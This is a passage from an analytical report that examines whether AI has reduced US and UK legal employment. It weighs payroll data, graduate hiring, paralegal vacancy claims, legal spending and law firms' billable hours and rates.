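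A wrong or invented citation is easier to catch than a missed clause, because the lawyer can look it up. To check for missed clauses, the firm could read a sample of the unflagged contracts or run a second model over them, though the second model would help less if it tends to miss the same clauses as the first. The firm could also accept the risk, as it already does with tired associates, provided the AI doesn't miss more clauses than they do.

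All-pass scores don't show how serious the missed points are, since a trivial omission and a disastrous one both fail the task. If most are trivial, a draft that meets 96% of the criteria is already good enough to let a partner work with fewer associates. If many are serious, the firm still has to pay someone to look for them, and it saves at most the time spent typing the first draft. In either case, a model that fails nearly three-quarters of its tasks isn't ready to send work straight to a client, which Suleyman's forecast of full automation by August 2027 would require.

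## Total legal employment and spending since 2022

Total legal employment in the United States is still rising, though it should be falling if software were already replacing legal workers in large numbers. The legal services industry had 1,251,200 jobs in October 2026, 22,800 more than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That was a record (Law360, *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October*), higher than in any month of 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

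### The monthly payroll count

| Month | Jobs in US legal services |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1,223,500 |
| October 2025 | 1,228,400 |
| July 2026 | 1,245,200 |
| August 2026 | 1,248,000 |
| September 2026 | 1,248,800 |
| October 2026 | 1,251,200 |

Legal industry employment grew 1.8% over the year to July, according to figures Mehta reports. An 18-month run of growth that began in September 2024 ended in March 2026, when the industry lost 700 jobs, according to ABA Journal's *Job growth in legal industry slows for first time since 2024*. The current run of growth began in April.

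The jobs report released on 4 December showed that US employers as a whole cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and revisions lowered the totals for September and October by a combined 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). October's record for legal employment was also a preliminary estimate, so it could still change.

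Most monthly changes in legal employment are too small to mean much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) explains that the payroll survey covers about 26% of US payroll jobs and that the bureau revises each estimate twice as late replies come in. Law360's *Legal Sector Adds 2K Jobs, For 6th Straight Month Of Growth* reported a gain of about 2,000 for September, which the bureau revised to 800 a month later. Law360's *Legal Sector Jobs Spike With Work 'Churning Right Along'* called June's gain of 5,100 the largest in more than two years. But Read (2026), in *Legal Services Hiring Started New Year Off With A Bang*, had reported a gain of 5,500 for January, so the bureau must have later cut January's figure.

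The yearly correction is much larger. Each year the bureau resets the survey to match the unemployment insurance tax records that nearly all employers file. In January 2026, FRED, a database that republishes the bureau's figures, showed 1,205,800 legal jobs for October 2025 (*All Employees, Legal Services*, 2026). The bureau now puts that month at 1,228,400. The correction added 22,600 jobs, almost exactly as many as the industry gained over the following year, so comparing a total published in 2025 with one published now gives roughly twice the real growth. The next correction is due in February 2027 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

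### Who is in the count

The survey sorts jobs by the employer's main business, so the series includes a law firm's receptionist but not a bank's in-house lawyer. It also excludes judges, because they work for governments. Press reports often wrongly treat the series as a count of legal professionals. ABA Journal and Read both describe the jobs as "lawyer, paralegal and other law-related professional roles".

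The bureau's occupational figures for 2024 imply that legal services had about 441,000 jobs for lawyers and 278,000 for paralegals. Other workers held around 40% of the industry's roughly 1.2 million jobs. The payroll survey also excludes self-employed people whose businesses are unincorporated, so it misses many lawyers who practise alone and probably many partners, who don't draw a wage.

The series doesn't record seniority, so it doesn't change when a firm replaces a first-year associate with a lawyer ten years out of law school. Large shifts between occupations can also leave it unchanged. If law firms had cut 15,000 legal secretaries in the year to October, about a tenth of the country's total, and added 37,800 other people, the industry's employment would have reached the same record.

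Mehta (2026) wrote in *Legal Jobs by the Numbers So Far in 2026* that many of the new jobs were for paralegals, legal secretaries and related staff. That may be true, but the payroll figures can't confirm it.

### Lawyers, paralegals and legal secretaries

The best evidence on lawyers as an occupation comes from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. Zhang and colleagues used it to count salaried lawyers in 42 states up to 2024. They fitted a trend to 2010–2019, when the number of lawyers employed by law firms grew about 1.6% a year, and extended it forward.

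| Year | Salaried law-firm lawyers, compared with the 2010–19 trend |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 8.7% above |
| 2022 | 7.9% above |
| 2023 | 7.2% above |
| 2024 | 4.1% above |

Because the trend rises, these figures imply that law firms employed about as many salaried lawyers in 2024 as in 2022. Even before the pandemic, the count typically differed from its trend by about 2%, so a real change of 2% or 3% in either direction would be hard to detect. The same calculation implies that the number of in-house lawyers grew by about 8% over those two years.

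The timing makes it hard to attribute the flat numbers at law firms to AI. At the end of 2024, fewer than 20% of legal workers used generative AI at work. Firms had also hired heavily during the boom of 2021 and 2022, so a pause afterwards isn't surprising. The survey data end just as AI use starts to rise quickly, and only a few months into the 18-month run of payroll growth.

In their one test relevant to paralegals, Zhang and colleagues compared the share of businesses using AI with the number of paralegals employed across 19 industries outside legal services. A ten-percentage-point rise in AI use was associated with almost no change in paralegal jobs, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 17% to a rise of about 19%, so the test could have missed a serious loss. It also covers at most a quarter of paralegals, because the rest work in the legal services industry. The AI figures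 include any use in the business, such as a marketing department's chatbot.

Changes in legal secretary employment are the hardest to see in the industry total because the occupation is so small. The official projection is a 6% fall between 2024 and 2034, or about 900 jobs a year, which is fewer than the 1,200 jobs the bureau cut from its first estimate for September alone. Even if the decline were five times as fast, total industry employment could easily keep setting records.

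### Spending before and after ChatGPT

Spending on legal services has also grown. Zhang and colleagues adjusted three series for inflation in legal prices and compared each with its trend in the 2010s.

| Series | Yearly trend, 2010–19 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending on legal services | −0.3% | 6.6% above | 6.9% above | 12.1% above |
| Law-firm revenue from business customers | −0.8% (2012–19) | 0.1% below | 2.0% above | 5.5% above |
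| Am Law 100 revenue | +1.8% | 5.0% above | 8.3% above | 11.4% above |

Most of the 12.1% gap between household spending and its trend is older than generative AI. Household spending was already 8.7% above trend in 2021 and 8.9% above it in 2022. Spending then fell by about 2.5% over two years and rose about 4.5% in 2025, for an overall increase of only about 2% since 2022. The rest of the gap comes from the jump in 2021 and from a trend line that slopes slightly downwards.

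Am Law 100 revenue also peaked in 2021, at 10% above trend, when companies were doing an unusual number of deals. It then fell back before passing that level in 2025. The ranking is a poor guide to how much legal work Americans are buying, because it includes revenue from offices outside the United States and its total rises whenever a member merges with a firm outside the top 100.

Revenue from business customers best fits the timing expected of an AI effect, since it was on trend in 2023 and then rose about 4% in real terms over the next two years. But tariffs, new regulation and a recovery in deals also gave companies reasons to use lawyers in 2025, and a national total can't separate their effects from any effect of AI.

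Legal work doesn't seem to have become cheaper. Am Law 100 revenue grew 13.0% in 2025 before adjusting for inflation and about 4.7% after, which implies that legal prices rose around 8% in a single year. The Jevons argument is that lower prices create more demand, so it probably doesn't explain the rise in spending in 2025.

Price indexes can be inaccurate when the way people work changes, though. If a contract review goes from ten hours at $600 an hour to four hours at $700, the client pays less than half as much, but an index based on the hourly rate would rise 17%. If that happened often in 2025, the official figures would overstate the rise in prices and understate the growth in legal work. But legal workers are saving only a few percent of their hours, so the error is probably too small to turn an 8% increase into a fall.

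### Did hours fall where the models are best?

National totals combine practice areas that AI might affect very differently. If AI is taking work away from law firms, hours should have fallen most in the areas where the models perform best. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing Thomson Reuters' record of billable hours at large US firms with Claude Sonnet 4.6's results on 1,251 tasks from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. They measured the model's performance by the share of criteria it met in each practice area.

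| Practice | Criteria the model met | Hours in 2022 (2019 = 100) | Hours in 2025 (2019 = 100) | Change, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent litigation | 85.7% | 88 | 85 | −2.7% |
| Patent applications | 85.7% | 97 | 96 | −0.1% |
| Tax | 83.9% | 95 | 93 | −2.8% |
| Litigation | 82.4% | 99 | 108 | +8.8% |
| Bankruptcy | 81.9% | 86 | 90 | +4.3% |
| Corporate | 81.3% | 105 | 109 | +3.5% |
| Labour and employment | 80.9% | 100 | 106 | +5.3% |
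| Real estate | 80.2% | 104 | 102 | −1.6% |

The table appears at first to fit the prediction, since the three practices with the highest scores all lost hours and four of the other five gained. The rank correlation between the score and the change in hours is −0.36, where −1 would mean opposite rankings and 0 would mean no relationship between them.

With only eight practices, though, a correlation of that size would turn up by chance more than a third of the time. It would have to be about −0.74 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The correlation also depends on counting patent work twice, because Zhang and colleagues gave the benchmark's single intellectual property score to both patent practices. Without those two, the correlation is −0.03, or almost zero.

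The longer history weakens the AI explanation further. The correlation between the 2026 scores and hours in 2022 is −0.65, stronger than the correlation for the years after ChatGPT. The practices where AI now does well had already shrunk in 2022, and a model released in 2026 can't have caused that.

In 2019 large firms' hours fell 3.0% in patent litigation, 2.0% in tax and 1.3% in patent applications. All three did better in 2024–25 than in 2019, and tax was growing slightly. Zhang and colleagues don't settle on a cause for the earlier decline, but they note that hours also depend on deal cycles, interest rates, pricing and how much work clients take in-house. For patent applications, a move in-house seems the most plausible cause, because a company that files many every year can keep its own specialist busy. Such a company could also send the work to a smaller firm, whose hours wouldn't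 appear in the large-firm data.

The scores are a weak measure of AI's ability across a whole practice area. The highest and lowest are less than six percentage points apart, and another benchmark gives a different order. Real estate comes last on Harvey's test, but on ContractBench the models did best on commercial leases and much worse on intellectual property licences. Real estate lawyers might therefore appear the least or the most exposed to AI, depending on which documents a test includes.

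### What would have happened without AI

Measuring AI's effect on legal employment would require knowing what total employment would be today without AI, and nobody has that number. A crude substitute is to compare law with other office industries over the same year, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics payroll tables.

| Industry | Change in jobs, October 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | +2.9% |
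| Management, scientific and technical consulting | +2.5% |
| Legal services | +1.9% |
| All private employers | +0.7% |
| Accounting, bookkeeping and payroll | no change |
| Advertising and public relations | −0.6% |
| Computer systems design | −1.1% |

Law did better than private employers in general, and better than accounting and computing, where much of the work also looks exposed to AI. Exposure alone doesn't explain these results, since it would put law near the bottom of this table. Each industry also has its own customers and its own cycle, so the accounting figure is a poor guide to, for example, how many lawyers a company needs when it is being sued.

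Lawyers are busy for reasons unrelated to AI tools, such as dealmaking and litigation. Mehta reports that recruiters saw strong demand in the spring of 2026 from finance, real estate and mergers, all of which depend heavily on interest rates and credit. In the 89 federal districts that Zhang and colleagues studied, the number of non-prisoner civil cases in which every party had a lawyer rose 21% between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025, though the 2025 total was still 3% below the 2019 level.

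Government policy also creates legal work, sometimes quickly. Federal courts received 12,479 immigration cases in fiscal 2025, up from an average of 3,316 a year between 2010 and 2022. Most of the increase came from petitions by detained immigrants during the administration's enforcement surge, and the person suing had a lawyer in about three-quarters of the immigration cases. Law360's *Legal Job Market Surges With Special Litigation, Gov't Work* partly attributed the industry's growth in May to government work, though the industry added only 1,200 jobs that month.

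After the legal industry lost 700 jobs in March, one recruiter quoted by ABA Journal blamed worries about private credit, Iran and the lack of an interest rate cut. Those worries may have been real, but the loss was less than 0.1% of the industry's jobs, small enough that a routine revision could erase it. Job cuts at two large firms, McDermott Will & Schulte and A&O Shearman, also had an explanation other than AI, since both firms had recently merged.

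Because so much else was affecting legal employment, AI could have reduced it without causing a visible fall. Legal workers reported that AI saved them 0.4% of their hours at the end of 2024 and 3.5% in the second quarter of 2026. If firms had turned all of this saving into fewer jobs and clients had sent no extra work in response, the industry would have lost about 2% of its jobs a year to AI, or roughly 25,000. To still grow by 1.9%, it would have needed underlying growth of about 4%. That is fast for law, but not absurd in a year when lawyers' hours rose 4.8% in Wells Fargo's sample of mostly large firms.

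Legal employment may also be growing at least as fast as it would have without AI, if growth in the 2010s is the right guide. The number of salaried lawyers at law firms grew by 1.6% a year in that decade, and payroll employment across the whole industry is now growing at 1.9%. These figures cover different groups of workers, so their similarity may be a coincidence.

Growth in other legal jobs is much less likely to have offset a very large loss to AI. If AI had already removed a fifth of the industry's jobs, the remaining jobs would have had to grow by 25% to restore the total. Business customers' real spending rose about 4% in two years. The employment data can't rule out a loss of 2% or 3%, but they do rule out that anything close to the near-total automation Suleyman expects by August 2027 had happened by this autumn.

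The totals since 2022 are less informative about next year, because employment can take a long time to respond to a new tool. If a tool saves each associate three hours a week, that is only a fraction of one person's job. The firm may let people go home earlier, put the time into better briefs, or not replace the next associate who leaves. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about in-house departments, where lawyers with better tools can take on more work before the company changes its headcount.

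When the market is busy, firms also have little reason to find out how few people they need. In a downturn, a partner who has spent two years using AI to get through a backlog might discover that the team can manage with three associates instead of four. If so, the job losses would come during the downturn, and it would again be hard to tell how many AI had caused.

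## Hiring of graduates, paralegals and support staff

Total legal employment can grow while firms take on fewer beginners. In the United States, fewer law graduates found jobs in 2025 than in 2024, and fewer went to the largest firms. In Britain, job boards list far fewer paralegal vacancies than in 2023. But much of both declines seems to have happened before most legal workers used AI.

### The class of 2025

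In August 2026, the National Association for Law Placement (NALP) published employment figures for the class of 2025, covering nearly all US law graduates about ten months after they finished. The resulting headlines were contradictory. Law360's *Law Grad Employment Remains High As BigLaw Drives Hires* described a near-record year led by large firms, while LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) stressed that these firms had hired fewer graduates. "Cutting" here means fewer new hires, not layoffs. NALP's *Strong Entry-Level Legal Employment Persists* (2026) supports both accounts, and Gray and Taylor (2026), in *Employment for the Class of 2025*, give the full counts.

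| | Class of 2024 | Class of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 38,937 | 36,206 | −7.0% |
| Employment rate | 93.4% | 92.8% | −0.6 points |
| Graduates with jobs | 35,335 | 32,619 | −7.7% |
| Jobs in law firms of any size | 20,810 | 19,869 | −4.5% |
| Jobs in firms of more than 500 lawyers | 7,126 | 6,588 | −7.5% |
| Those firms' share of all jobs | 20.2% | 20.2% | none |

Firms of more than 500 lawyers hired more graduates than firms of any other size, and their hiring also fell the most. Because the whole graduating class shrank, the share of employed graduates working at these firms was the same as a year earlier.

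The overall fall of about 2,700 jobs is weak evidence about demand. NALP counts the jobs graduates took, not the jobs employers offered, and when 93% of graduates find work, a class that is 7% smaller will take about 7% fewer jobs. If the employment rate had stayed at 93.4%, the class of 2025 would have taken only about 200 more jobs.

But James Leipold, a former head of NALP, argues in *The Job Market for New Law Grads* that a bigger class would have had considerably weaker outcomes. If the class had been as large as the previous one and had found no extra jobs, about 86% would have been employed. That is the worst case, since some of the additional graduates would surely have found work.

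Class size is less likely to explain the fall at the largest firms, because they turn away many applicants and could probably have filled another 538 places. Mergers may also hide part of the decline, because when two firms of 300 lawyers combine, their new graduates are counted in the top size category. Even so, the largest firms hired 6,588 graduates, about two-thirds more than from the class of 2014, when the number last fell.

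Some of the other losses had nothing to do with AI. The federal government froze hiring in January 2025 and withdrew offers that students had already accepted. It hired about 690 graduates, down from nearly 1,100. Public interest employers, many of which lost federal funding, hired about 475 fewer.

Nikia Gray, NALP's executive director, asks whether the decline in law-firm hiring is a correction after several extraordinary years or a structural shift driven partly by generative AI. Graduates' jobs with businesses are at their lowest level in 35 years, which Gray sees as a possible sign of such a shift. But a record 84.6% of the class got jobs that require a law licence, and Taylor notes in the same report that graduates usually take fewer other jobs when they can work as lawyers. The low level of business jobs could therefore mean that graduates had better options.

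### The two-year delay

Large US firms choose most of their new lawyers about two years before they start. They recruit law students as summer associates, who work at the firm between their second and third years of law school and usually return after graduation. A firm recruiting for the summer of 2026 is already deciding how many first-year associates it will want in the autumn of 2027 (LawJournalNewsletters, 2025).

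Summer classes are a good preview of graduate hiring. According to NALP's *Law Student Recruiting Moves Earlier as Employer-Sponsored Hiring Expands, New Report Finds* (2026), firms offered permanent jobs to 97% of their 2025 summer associates, and associates accepted 89% of those offers. The table shows AI use at the time firms were recruiting each graduating class.

| Graduating class | When firms mostly recruited it | Summer recruitment | AI use at the time |
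|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2023 | 9 summer associates per office, down from 10 | Firms were starting trials |
| 2026 | 2024 | 8 per office | Under 20% of US legal workers |
| 2027 | Spring 2025 | Total offers up 0.4% | Around half to two-thirds of US legal workers |

Summer classes shrank while few lawyers used AI tools, and offers levelled off once most did. If AI were behind the decline, one would expect nearly the opposite. Students also accepted 52% of the offers for summer 2026, up from 49%, so if the same offices answered the survey in both years, they filled about 6% more places.

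Leipold blames the contraction at large firms on uncertainty about how generative AI will affect their business. Managing partners could have had that worry in 2023 even if they had not used the software. But firms had also just been through a hiring boom, which gave them a reason to slow down regardless of AI. According to Above the Law, it is far too early to say that AI is reducing the need for large entry-level classes.

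Some of the figures for summer 2026 are discouraging. The median office made only four offers, the fewest on record, so larger programmes must have made up for cuts elsewhere. Large-firm jobs will probably fall again for the class of 2026, because firms have already hired most of it from the smaller summer classes of 2025. Leipold wrote in an earlier article, *NALP: Accelerating Recruiting Trends Amidst Market Slowdown*, that summer classes at the largest firms were the smallest since 2012.

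Law schools have been admitting more people, and the class of 2028 is the largest entering class in 13 years. Its employment rate could fall because of its size, even if firms hire as many graduates as before.

Firms are also making offers earlier, which suggests they don't expect software to replace the people they are hiring. They made 85% of their offers for summer 2026 before July 2025, compared with 34% by the same point in the previous cycle. One in ten offices with a programme for first-year students offered some of those students jobs for two summers at once. A post on TaxProf Blog argues that we will know firms rely more on AI than on junior staff when they stop spending so much to secure people who won't start for 30 months.

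How early firms recruit is a reasonable test of their demand for graduates, but competition complicates it. A firm that now wants 20 good graduates instead of 30 still has to recruit early if its rivals do. The number of offers is therefore more informative than their timing. The next figures, from NALP's *2026 Survey of Legal Employers on Summer Program Recruiting* (2026), will cover recruitment for summer 2027. Responses were due on 21 August.

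### Graduates against experienced lawyers

If AI is replacing beginners, firms should be shifting their hiring towards experienced lawyers. They do hire more laterals, who come from another employer, than graduates. Laterals made up 51.4% of the associates that the 200 largest US firms hired in 2025, and 62.4% at midsize firms, according to SurePoint's *Law School to Law Firm* (2026). Mehta reports a similar split from a NALP Foundation survey of 141 US and Canadian firms, which hired 3,296 laterals and 3,039 entry-level associates.

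SurePoint, which sells software to law firms, found that lateral hires had outnumbered graduate hires at the largest firms in six of the past eight years, so the pattern began well before lawyers had useful AI.

The change from 2024 to 2025 fits the pessimistic view better. NALP's *Lateral Hiring Across U.S. Law Firms Sees Robust Growth in 2025* (2026) describes strong growth in experienced hires in the same year that the largest firms took fewer graduates. The two-year delay in graduate hiring could also explain this. A firm that gets a rush of deals in March can hire a fourth-year associate by the summer, but the number of graduates who arrive that autumn depends mostly on what partners expected two years before. AI would become the more convincing explanation only if firms kept favouring experienced hires for several more years.

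Starting pay is not much help in judging demand for graduates. The median salary for graduates in law firms fell 3.1% to $155,000, but NALP attributes this to mergers and a change in the mix of firms, and says firms have not broadly cut starting salaries. The median at firms of more than 500 lawyers is $225,000.

### The 61% fall in British paralegal vacancies

The British claim that paralegal vacancies have fallen by more than 60% since 2023 comes from GenieAI, a legal technology company that stands to gain commercially if people believe AI can do paralegals' work. According to The Global Recruiter, GenieAI found that paralegal vacancies had fallen about 21% over the past year on all three job boards it examined, Adzuna, Reed and LinkedIn. The larger figure, a 61% fall since August 2023, comes from Adzuna alone.

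GenieAI contrasts the paralegal figure with the number of practising solicitors in England and Wales, which rose 3.1% in a year to a record 176,440. But the paralegal figure covers only new job advertisements, which can fall even when the number of jobs doesn't.

A fairer comparison is with other vacancies and other hiring.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Paralegal vacancies, Adzuna | August 2023 to mid-2026 | −61% |
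| All UK vacancies, Adzuna | Late 2023 to July 2026 | about −21% |
| Paralegal vacancies, three job boards | Year to mid-2026 | −21% |
| Legal secretary vacancies | Year to mid-2026 | −37% |
| Graduate vacancies, Adzuna | Year to July 2026 | −45% |
| All UK vacancies, official survey | Year to spring 2026 | −7% |
| Entry-level legal assistants hired, LinkedIn | Year to April 2026 | −14% |
| All UK hiring, LinkedIn | Year to April 2026 | −14% |

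Part of the 61% fall reflects a general slump in vacancies. Adzuna's total dropped below one million near the end of 2023 (McCulloch, 2023, *UK vacancies fall below one million for first time in two years*) and was 791,490 in July 2026 (The Global Recruiter, 2026, *Graduate Vacancies Hit Low in Adzuna Report*). If paralegal vacancies had fallen only as much as others on the site, they would be down by a little over a fifth. They have roughly halved relative to those other vacancies, so the slump leaves much of the fall unexplained.

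The choice of starting month might explain some of the rest. Vacancies on another job board, Jooble, more than tripled between July and August 2023 and have not jumped like that since, according to Workplace Journal's *Job postings fall by over 40% since 2023 following NIC rise*. There's no evidence that Adzuna had the same spike in paralegal jobs, but if it did, measuring from August 2023 would exaggerate the fall.

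The timing also raises doubts about whether AI caused the fall. If vacancies on Adzuna fell 61% in total and 21% in the final year, they must already have been down by about half in mid-2025. US legal workers took up AI mainly from early 2025, so unless British firms adopted it much earlier, much of the fall came too soon for AI to explain. Vacancies for legal secretaries, by contrast, fell 41% over the whole period and 37% in the last year, so they had fallen only about 6% before mid-2025. AI could more easily explain this later fall, but so could anything else that affected British employers in the past year.

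### Hires, interest rates and new routes to qualification

LinkedIn has data on people who started jobs, whereas a vacancy shows only an intention to hire. In *A snapshot of entry-level hiring in the UK* (2026), the AI & the Future of Work Unit, a British government team, used these data to compare entry-level and senior hiring. Hiring of entry-level legal assistants fell 14% in a year, the same as UK hiring as a whole. Across all legal jobs, entry-level hiring fell 12% and senior hiring fell 20%.

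That counts somewhat against the view that AI hurts juniors most. The unit warns that LinkedIn's members are not a representative sample, and many paralegals in small high-street firms may never update a profile. It also found that entry-level hiring dropped sharply in several other jobs that involve processing information, such as accountancy (down 29%) and software engineering (down 27%). The unit considers this consistent with an effect of AI but not proof of one, because employers in these fields have had plenty of applicants to choose from since the pandemic.

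According to the same brief, employers of legal assistants are short of people who can do audio typing, file management, document preparation and electronic filing, but have more applicants than they need with skills in legal research, legal writing and negotiation. This fits Autor and Thompson's less hopeful scenario for paralegals, in which software does the research and paralegals are left with the clerical work. But the mismatch may equally arise because many law graduates apply for assistant jobs when they can't get anything better.

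High interest rates are another possible cause, because they discourage house purchases and company takeovers, which give paralegals a lot of work. Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Already Showing Signs of Slashing UK Job Openings* (2025) cites a McKinsey analysis in which online job postings fell 31% between spring 2022 and spring 2025, amid slow growth and high borrowing rates. McKinsey found the steepest falls in occupations exposed to AI, so borrowing costs probably don't explain the whole decline. Separating the two explanations for paralegals would require vacancy figures by type of work, because higher rates should hurt property teams much more than, say, personal injury teams, whereas AI can draft documents for both.

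Employment costs matter as well. In August 2026 the Office for National Statistics attributed a five-year low in vacancies to smaller businesses pausing hiring or not replacing leavers because of costs (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026, *'Red flag for jobs market' as vacancies hit lowest level*). Professional, scientific and technical activities, the official category that includes law firms, had one of the biggest falls in vacancies. LinkedIn's UK head thinks AI is not the main reason for the hiring slump (Koopman, 2026, *'AI is not killing all these jobs'*).

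The effect of changes to how solicitors qualify is harder to assess. Future solicitors in England and Wales can now count paralegal work towards the two years of experience they need, which should attract more applicants to paralegal jobs but not necessarily reduce vacancies. A careers column, *How could working as a paralegal help me become a solicitor?* (2026), says that paralegal opportunities have "certainly increased in recent years", which seems inconsistent with GenieAI's figures.

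The reform could still reduce advertising, because paralegals who need two years of experience have a reason to stay in their jobs and some firms can now recruit through universities. Kent Law School, for example, places its students in paralegal jobs at partner firms, which may then have less need to advertise publicly. Such schemes would have to be very common to account for much of a 61% fall. BARBRI's *Budget 2025* (2025) describes a separate change, an age limit on funding for solicitor apprenticeships, but this began only in January 2026, too late to explain most of the fall.

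The general slump and employers' costs therefore seem to explain a substantial part of the British decline. AI may have added to it, especially for secretaries in the past year, but the 61% figure alone is poor evidence that AI has replaced paralegals.

### Junior jobs across the economy

Comparing employers avoids some of these problems, because a recession or a rise in interest rates affects nearly every employer. King's College London (2025) summarises a study that compared British firms by how exposed their workforces are to AI. At highly exposed firms, total employment fell by 4.5% on average and junior positions by 5.8%. These firms also became 16.3 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies. Average pay rose by more than £1,300, partly because a larger share of the remaining staff were senior.

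This is the pattern that Garicano and others predict for law firms, but the study covers the whole economy. Job listings fell most for technical roles such as software engineers and data analysts, and the summary includes no separate result for law. Technology companies and law firms may react differently even if both are highly exposed.

Exposed firms may also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Many technology and finance companies hired heavily after the pandemic and then cut back, which could easily affect a comparison by exposure. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, one of the exposure papers discussed earlier, makes a related objection in its title. If exposed jobs were already deteriorating, the same causes may explain their later decline.

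Junior hiring was falling outside law too. HRreview's *Entry-level jobs have declined since ChatGPT launch, data shows* reports that entry-level vacancies of all kinds on Adzuna fell by about 32% between November 2022 and May 2025. Graduate vacancies dropped from 15,397 to 8,383 in the year to July 2026, according to The London Economic. That 45% fall is about twice as large as the one for paralegals over a similar period, so the decline in junior hiring in Britain is not unusually severe in law.

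### What legal employers report

In a 2026 study by Relativity, which sells software for reviewing legal documents, 57.9% of respondents in the legal industry said AI had not affected hiring, 24.2% said it had increased hiring and 9.2% said it had decreased it. The article reporting these results is titled *AI has boosted recruitment in legal professions worldwide* (So, 2026), but fewer than a quarter of respondents reported an increase.

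The survey covered 700 legal professionals in about 20 countries, including legal technologists and IT staff, whose own departments may well be growing because of AI. Each answer also counts equally, regardless of the organisation's size. If a firm of 2,000 lawyers hires 30 fewer graduates and three small firms each hire one technologist, the survey could record three increases and one decrease even though total hires fall by 27.

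People may also not notice a small effect. A legal department that would have hired a second paralegal next year, but finds it can manage with one, has no cut to report. Yet 82.8% of respondents said AI had helped their organisation reduce costs. Some of these savings probably came from spending less on outside lawyers and suppliers, so the jobs at risk might be at other firms. The survey is good evidence against large, obvious cuts so far, but it is not much use for detecting gradual ones.

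### Legal engineers and other new roles

AI has also created jobs for legal engineers, who turn legal work into software processes, for example by setting up an AI tool to review contracts the way a particular team wants. Jana Elmore, a litigation associate at A&O Shearman with ten years' experience and no technical background, took such a job at Legora, a legal AI company. Krajelis (2026), in *The rise of the legal engineer*, reports that companies and law firms are competing for people who know both law and technology, though the job title has no fixed definition.

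Krajelis cites a count of only 46 lawyers who left the 200 largest US firms for AI companies in the first half of 2026, 15 of whom became legal engineers. The count excludes people who moved from smaller firms or who do similar work inside a law firm, but there would have to be a great many of them for the total to be significant compared with the 538 graduate jobs that disappeared at the largest firms in one year. Many of the lawyers who leave also give up legal work, according to Law360 Pulse's *BigLaw Talent Flows To AI Firms, Often Beyond Legal*.

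*New-law job titles are outpacing the market* reports that job postings combining law with technology or process work rose about 99% on the hiring platform Legal.io between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. But the platform's total postings rose 61%, so their share grew only from roughly 1.9% to 2.4%.

Law firms are recruiting technologists too. LawFuel reports that Cooley, a large US firm, is hiring for 14 technology positions at its new AI subsidiary, and that Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins and others are looking for technical staff. Most of these jobs are for engineers, so a law graduate who misses out on an associate position can't easily take one, and a paralegal probably can't either. Elmore's example suggests that even the jobs open to lawyers favour those who have already had the training that juniors need.

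### Paying juniors to learn

*AI Reshapes Junior Lawyer Roles In Training And Hiring* (Taddia, 2026) describes firms in Britain and elsewhere reconsidering how they train, use and hire junior lawyers. The US firm Ropes & Gray, for example, lets first-year associates spend about 20% of their annual hours target learning and experimenting with AI. That is 380 hours of a 1,900-hour target, rounded up to 400 in LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026). The time counts towards the target, but the firm doesn't bill clients for it. Trainees and recently qualified lawyers at its European offices can now take part too.

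At $600 an hour, 380 hours would bring in $228,000, slightly more than the $225,000 that a typical large firm pays a first-year associate. The real cost is lower if the associate wouldn't have had enough client work to fill those hours, or if clients would have refused to pay for a beginner. That is still a lot to spend on someone who might leave for a rival or for a company like Legora. It suggests that at least one large firm doesn't see its juniors as a cost to cut.

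However, the training mainly covers using and building AI tools. In one competition, 25 teams of summer and first-year associates built tools for the firm's own work. A junior could become very good at this and still not know which clause in a lease should worry a buyer. Roberts and Wilkins fear the profession will lose this kind of judgement.

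## Hours, billing rates and who keeps the time saved

When a firm bills by the hour, time saved by AI lowers the client's bill unless the firm raises its rate. The firm can also sell the spare hours to other clients. So far, firms seem to be benefiting more than clients. Large US firms are billing more hours than a year ago and charging much more per hour.

The figures below compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. The first row comes from the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index* (2025), and the other two come from its February and May 2026 editions.

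| Quarter | Billable hours ("demand") | Hours per lawyer ("productivity") | Worked rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | +3.9% | +0.4% | +7.4% |
| Q4 2025 | +3.3% | +0.4% | +7.1% |
| Q1 2026 | +2.7% | −0.4% | +7.0% |

Growth in hours held firm and worked rates rose steeply in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026). Zhang and colleagues chart third-quarter hours in four practices. Litigation and employment work stayed strong, tax recovered from a weak period, and intellectual property was roughly flat. These exclude company takeovers and property deals, which vary most with the economy, so they are only a partial guide to total hours.

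Other samples also show hours and billing rates rising, though by different amounts. Hours rose 4.8% in the first half of 2026 in Wells Fargo's data, and Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* describes record gains in billing rates. At firms based in Texas, hours rose only 2% but hourly rates rose 10.3%, according to Citi figures reported by Texas Lawbook.

Productivity, measured as hours per lawyer, fell in early 2026 because firms hired slightly faster than the work grew. If total hours rose 2.7% and hours per lawyer fell 0.4%, firms must have had about 3% more lawyers. Time-saving tools can also lower hours per lawyer, so the fall could be mistaken for a sign of AI.

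The last quarter of 2025 is a better test. Legal workers said AI saved them 4.0% of their hours, up from 0.4% a year earlier. If lawyers had billed less as a result, hours per lawyer would have fallen by three or four percent, but they rose 0.4%. Either the firms found other paid work to fill the time, or the lawyers spent it doing a more thorough job for the same client. The comparison is rough because the survey of time savings is small and includes people outside large firms. Some of the time saved may also have been on work that nobody billed for.

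The Thomson Reuters Institute prefers the measure "fees worked per lawyer", which it also calls "value per lawyer". This rose by about 6.6% on the first-quarter averages. The whole increase came from higher prices, so it measures value to the firm and not necessarily to the client.

### The ranks that took the extra hours

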